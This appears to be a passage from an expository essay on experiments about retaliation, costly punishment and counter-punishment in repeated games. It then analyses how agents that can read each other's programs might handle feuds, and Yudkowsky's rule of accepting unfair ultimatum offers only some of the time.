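Fudenberg and colleagues estimated how many people used each of 20 rules, then simulated what each rule would earn against that mixture. When cooperation produced the largest gain and one move in eight was reversed, Tit for Two Tats earned the most of the rules people used. Tit for Tat earned only 2 percent less, probably because many of its partners were forgiving enough to stop a feud. Permanent retaliation after the first defection earned 19 percent less, and constant defection 29 percent less. But when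 cooperation produced the smallest gain, constant defection earned the most.

In theory, a player could do slightly better still by defecting once at the start and then using Tit for Two Tats, but nobody seems to have tried this. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the main finding, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which succeeded.

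### Punishment and counter-punishment

In those experiments, people could retaliate only by defecting. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) added costly punishment to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without noise. In each round, its 104 participants chose whether to cooperate, defect or pay 1 to make the other player lose 4. Cooperating meant paying 1 to give the other player 2 in one version and 3 in another. Defecting meant taking 1 from the other player. Control groups could only cooperate or defect.

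The option to punish raised cooperation from 21 to 52 percent of decisions in the first version and from 43 to 60 percent in the second. Average payoffs did not change significantly, because the cost of punishing offset the gains from cooperation. People who punished more earned less, and in the first version the five highest earners never punished. The high earners retaliated by defecting, which earned them 1, rather than by punishing, which would have cost them 1.

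In one six-round match, a player cooperated but her partner defected, and she then punished her partner three times in a row. The partner defected once more and then punished her four times. They finished with −20 and −14, although constant cooperation would have given each of them 6. *I Dare You to Punish Me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012) calls such exchanges vendettas, meaning reciprocal punishment that harms both sides.

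The title *Winners don't punish* can mislead, because the winners may have benefited from other people's punishing. Players cooperated much more when punishment was possible, and even players who never punished gained from partners who feared being punished. The experiment shows that punishing was bad for the punisher, but not that the high earners would have done as well if nobody had punished.

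The review *Punishment* reports that most experiments in which punishment promotes cooperation give the target no chance to retaliate, and that there are signs journals favour positive results. Nikiforakis (2008) let targets retaliate in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*. According to an earlier version of the study, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), groups of four played ten rounds in which each person had 20 units and could contribute any number to a common project. Each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every member, so the group gained and the contributor lost. Members could then pay to reduce one another's income, and anyone targeted could pay to retaliate.

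In groups that changed every round, targets hit back after a quarter of the 136 punishments. More than half of those who retaliated returned exactly as many points as they had received, and 13 percent returned more. Without any punishment, people contributed an average of 3.6 units. With punishment and counter-punishment, the 2004 paper reports an average of 3.8, although its session averages imply about 5.0. Both are far below the 10.4 units in a control session where targets could not hit back.

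Nikiforakis concluded in 2008 that the threat of counter-punishment made cooperators less willing to punish free riders. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they would have without punishment.

People also seem to retaliate against punishment because they distrust the punisher's motives. *Experimental evidence shows that negative motive attribution drives counter-punishment* (Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis, 2020) reports an experiment in which one player could take up to 10 of another's 30 units. Either the victim or an uninvolved player could then reduce the taker's income, and the taker could retaliate. Takers retaliated against victims in 54.5 percent of cases but against uninvolved players in 32.8 percent, for the same range of punishments. The game had a single round, so takers could not have been trying to discourage later punishment.

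In a separate survey, 77 percent of respondents called a victim's punishment biased, even though it only equalized the two players' earnings. The experiment had just 96 participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the difference between the two groups was large.

If people resent punishment because they misunderstand its purpose, an explanation might help. Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, studied 48 groups of four whose members could recognise one another's actions from round to round. In some groups, people could attach a message to a punishment saying how much one ought to contribute and why. In others, people had to write a message whenever they retaliated. Either kind of message raised contributions and earnings. People did not punish significantly less, though they may have retaliated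 less often. When the researchers compared their results with earlier ones, they found no sign that counter-punishment reduced cooperation in groups like these. Nikiforakis's result may therefore depend on people being unable to recognise one another's actions from round to round.

### Feuds between agents that can read each other

People in these experiments had to guess one another's motives and could not tell in advance who would punish. In the study by Dreber and colleagues, players met a new anonymous partner in each match, so the experiment can't test whether people benefit from being known as punishers.

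Agents that can read each other's programs could avoid some feuds, since Ann could check whether Ben's program had defected on purpose. But her own program has to use that information. Two Tit for Tat programs could read all of each other's code and still take turns defecting after an error, because each responds only to the other's last recorded move. Reading the code also doesn't help if the two agents have different records of what happened, unless one of them can correct the mistake.

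Transparency might even make counter-punishment more effective at protecting defectors. In Nikiforakis's experiment, people held back from punishing because they feared retaliation. If Ann can see that Ben's program retaliates against anyone who punishes it, she can be certain of retaliation instead of just fearing it.

Agents that read each other perfectly may still have different standards of fairness. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis cite earlier research in which people were much more likely to retaliate when they disagreed about what was right.

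### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Suppose Ann proposes how to divide 12 units with Ben in an ultimatum game, where both get nothing if he refuses. Ben thinks 6 each is fair, but Ann offers him 5.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that Ben should accept this offer with a probability slightly below 6/7. At exactly 6/7, Ann would expect 6 units, the same as from an even split. If he accepts 85 percent of the time, she expects 7 × 0.85, or 5.95, so she gains nothing by asking for more. Ben expects 4.25, and together they keep 10.2 of the 12 units on average.

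If she offers to keep 8 and give him 4, the limit is 6/8, or 75 percent. Ben should go further below the limit this time, so that Ann expects less from a more unfair offer. If he accepts 73 percent of the time, she expects 5.84 and he expects 2.92, and together they lose 3.24 units on average.

Yudkowsky doesn't regard these refusals as retaliation, because Ben isn't trying to make Ann suffer and would refuse just as often if she had made an honest mistake. They are still costly punishment as defined here, since Ben gives up 5 units to deprive Ann of 7 in response to her offer. Ann must therefore have a reason to believe he will follow his rule, such as having read his program.

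Suppose Ann sincerely thinks she deserves 7 units because she did more of the work, and would rather insist on 7 than offer an even split. The table compares Yudkowsky's rule with refusing outright, and with refusing and then giving up 1 unit to take 3 from her.

| Ben's response to Ann's offer to keep 7 | Ann expects | Ben expects | Average joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 85 percent of the time | 5.95 | 4.25 | 1.8 |
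| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Refuse and retaliate | −3 | −1 | 16 |

All three responses would deter a self-interested Ann who was certain that Ben meant them, because she would get 6 from an even split. The harsher responses work better if she thinks he might accept anything instead of following his rule. Yudkowsky's rule then deters her only if she is more than 95 percent sure that Ben will follow it, compared with about 14 percent for outright refusal and 10 percent for retaliation. Yudkowsky's rule is therefore better suited to players who can read one another's programs than to strangers.

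Mistakes do less damage under Yudkowsky's rule. If Ben wrongly judges one fair offer in ten to be a demand for 7, the mistakes waste an average of 0.18 units per game under the rule, 1.2 if he always refuses such offers, and 1.6 if he also retaliates. The figures are the same if the offers are uneven but Ann had a good reason that Ben failed to understand.

A player may also pretend to have a demanding standard. Ann can't profit from this when Ben uses any of the three responses, because each leaves her with less than 6. But Ben might pretend to believe that he deserves 8. Under Yudkowsky's rule, he would then accept an even split slightly less than 4/6 of the time, and Ann would expect slightly less than 4 from offering it. If she only wants to maximize her own units, she will give him 8 and keep 4, so he gains 2 by lying. He could also get 8 by threatening to refuse anything less. If he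 threatens to retaliate as well, he can get even more, because she would rather give him all 12 units than end up with −3.

Ann can protect herself by following the same kind of rule. Suppose Ben accepts even splits 66 percent of the time, so an offer of an even split gives him 3.96 on average. If Ann offers him 8 half the time and an even split otherwise, he expects 5.98, slightly less than he would have got by being honest. Ann expects 3.98, and together they lose about 2 units. They lose the same amount if Ben is sincere, so neither has to work out whether the other is lying about what they consider fair. But the rule can't protect a player from false claims about facts. If Ben persuades Ann that he did most of the work, she may agree that he deserves 8.

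Yudkowsky's rule also lets a spiteful agent hurt the other while losing little itself. If Ann offers to keep 7 instead of 6, she lowers her own expected payoff by 0.05 and Ben's by 1.75. She would do this if she valued each unit he lost at more than about 3 percent of a unit of her own. If Ben always refused such offers, she would lose as much as he did. He could instead accept 75 percent of the time, so that she would lose 0.75 and he would lose 2.25, but then an honest disagreement would waste 3 units on average instead of 1.8.
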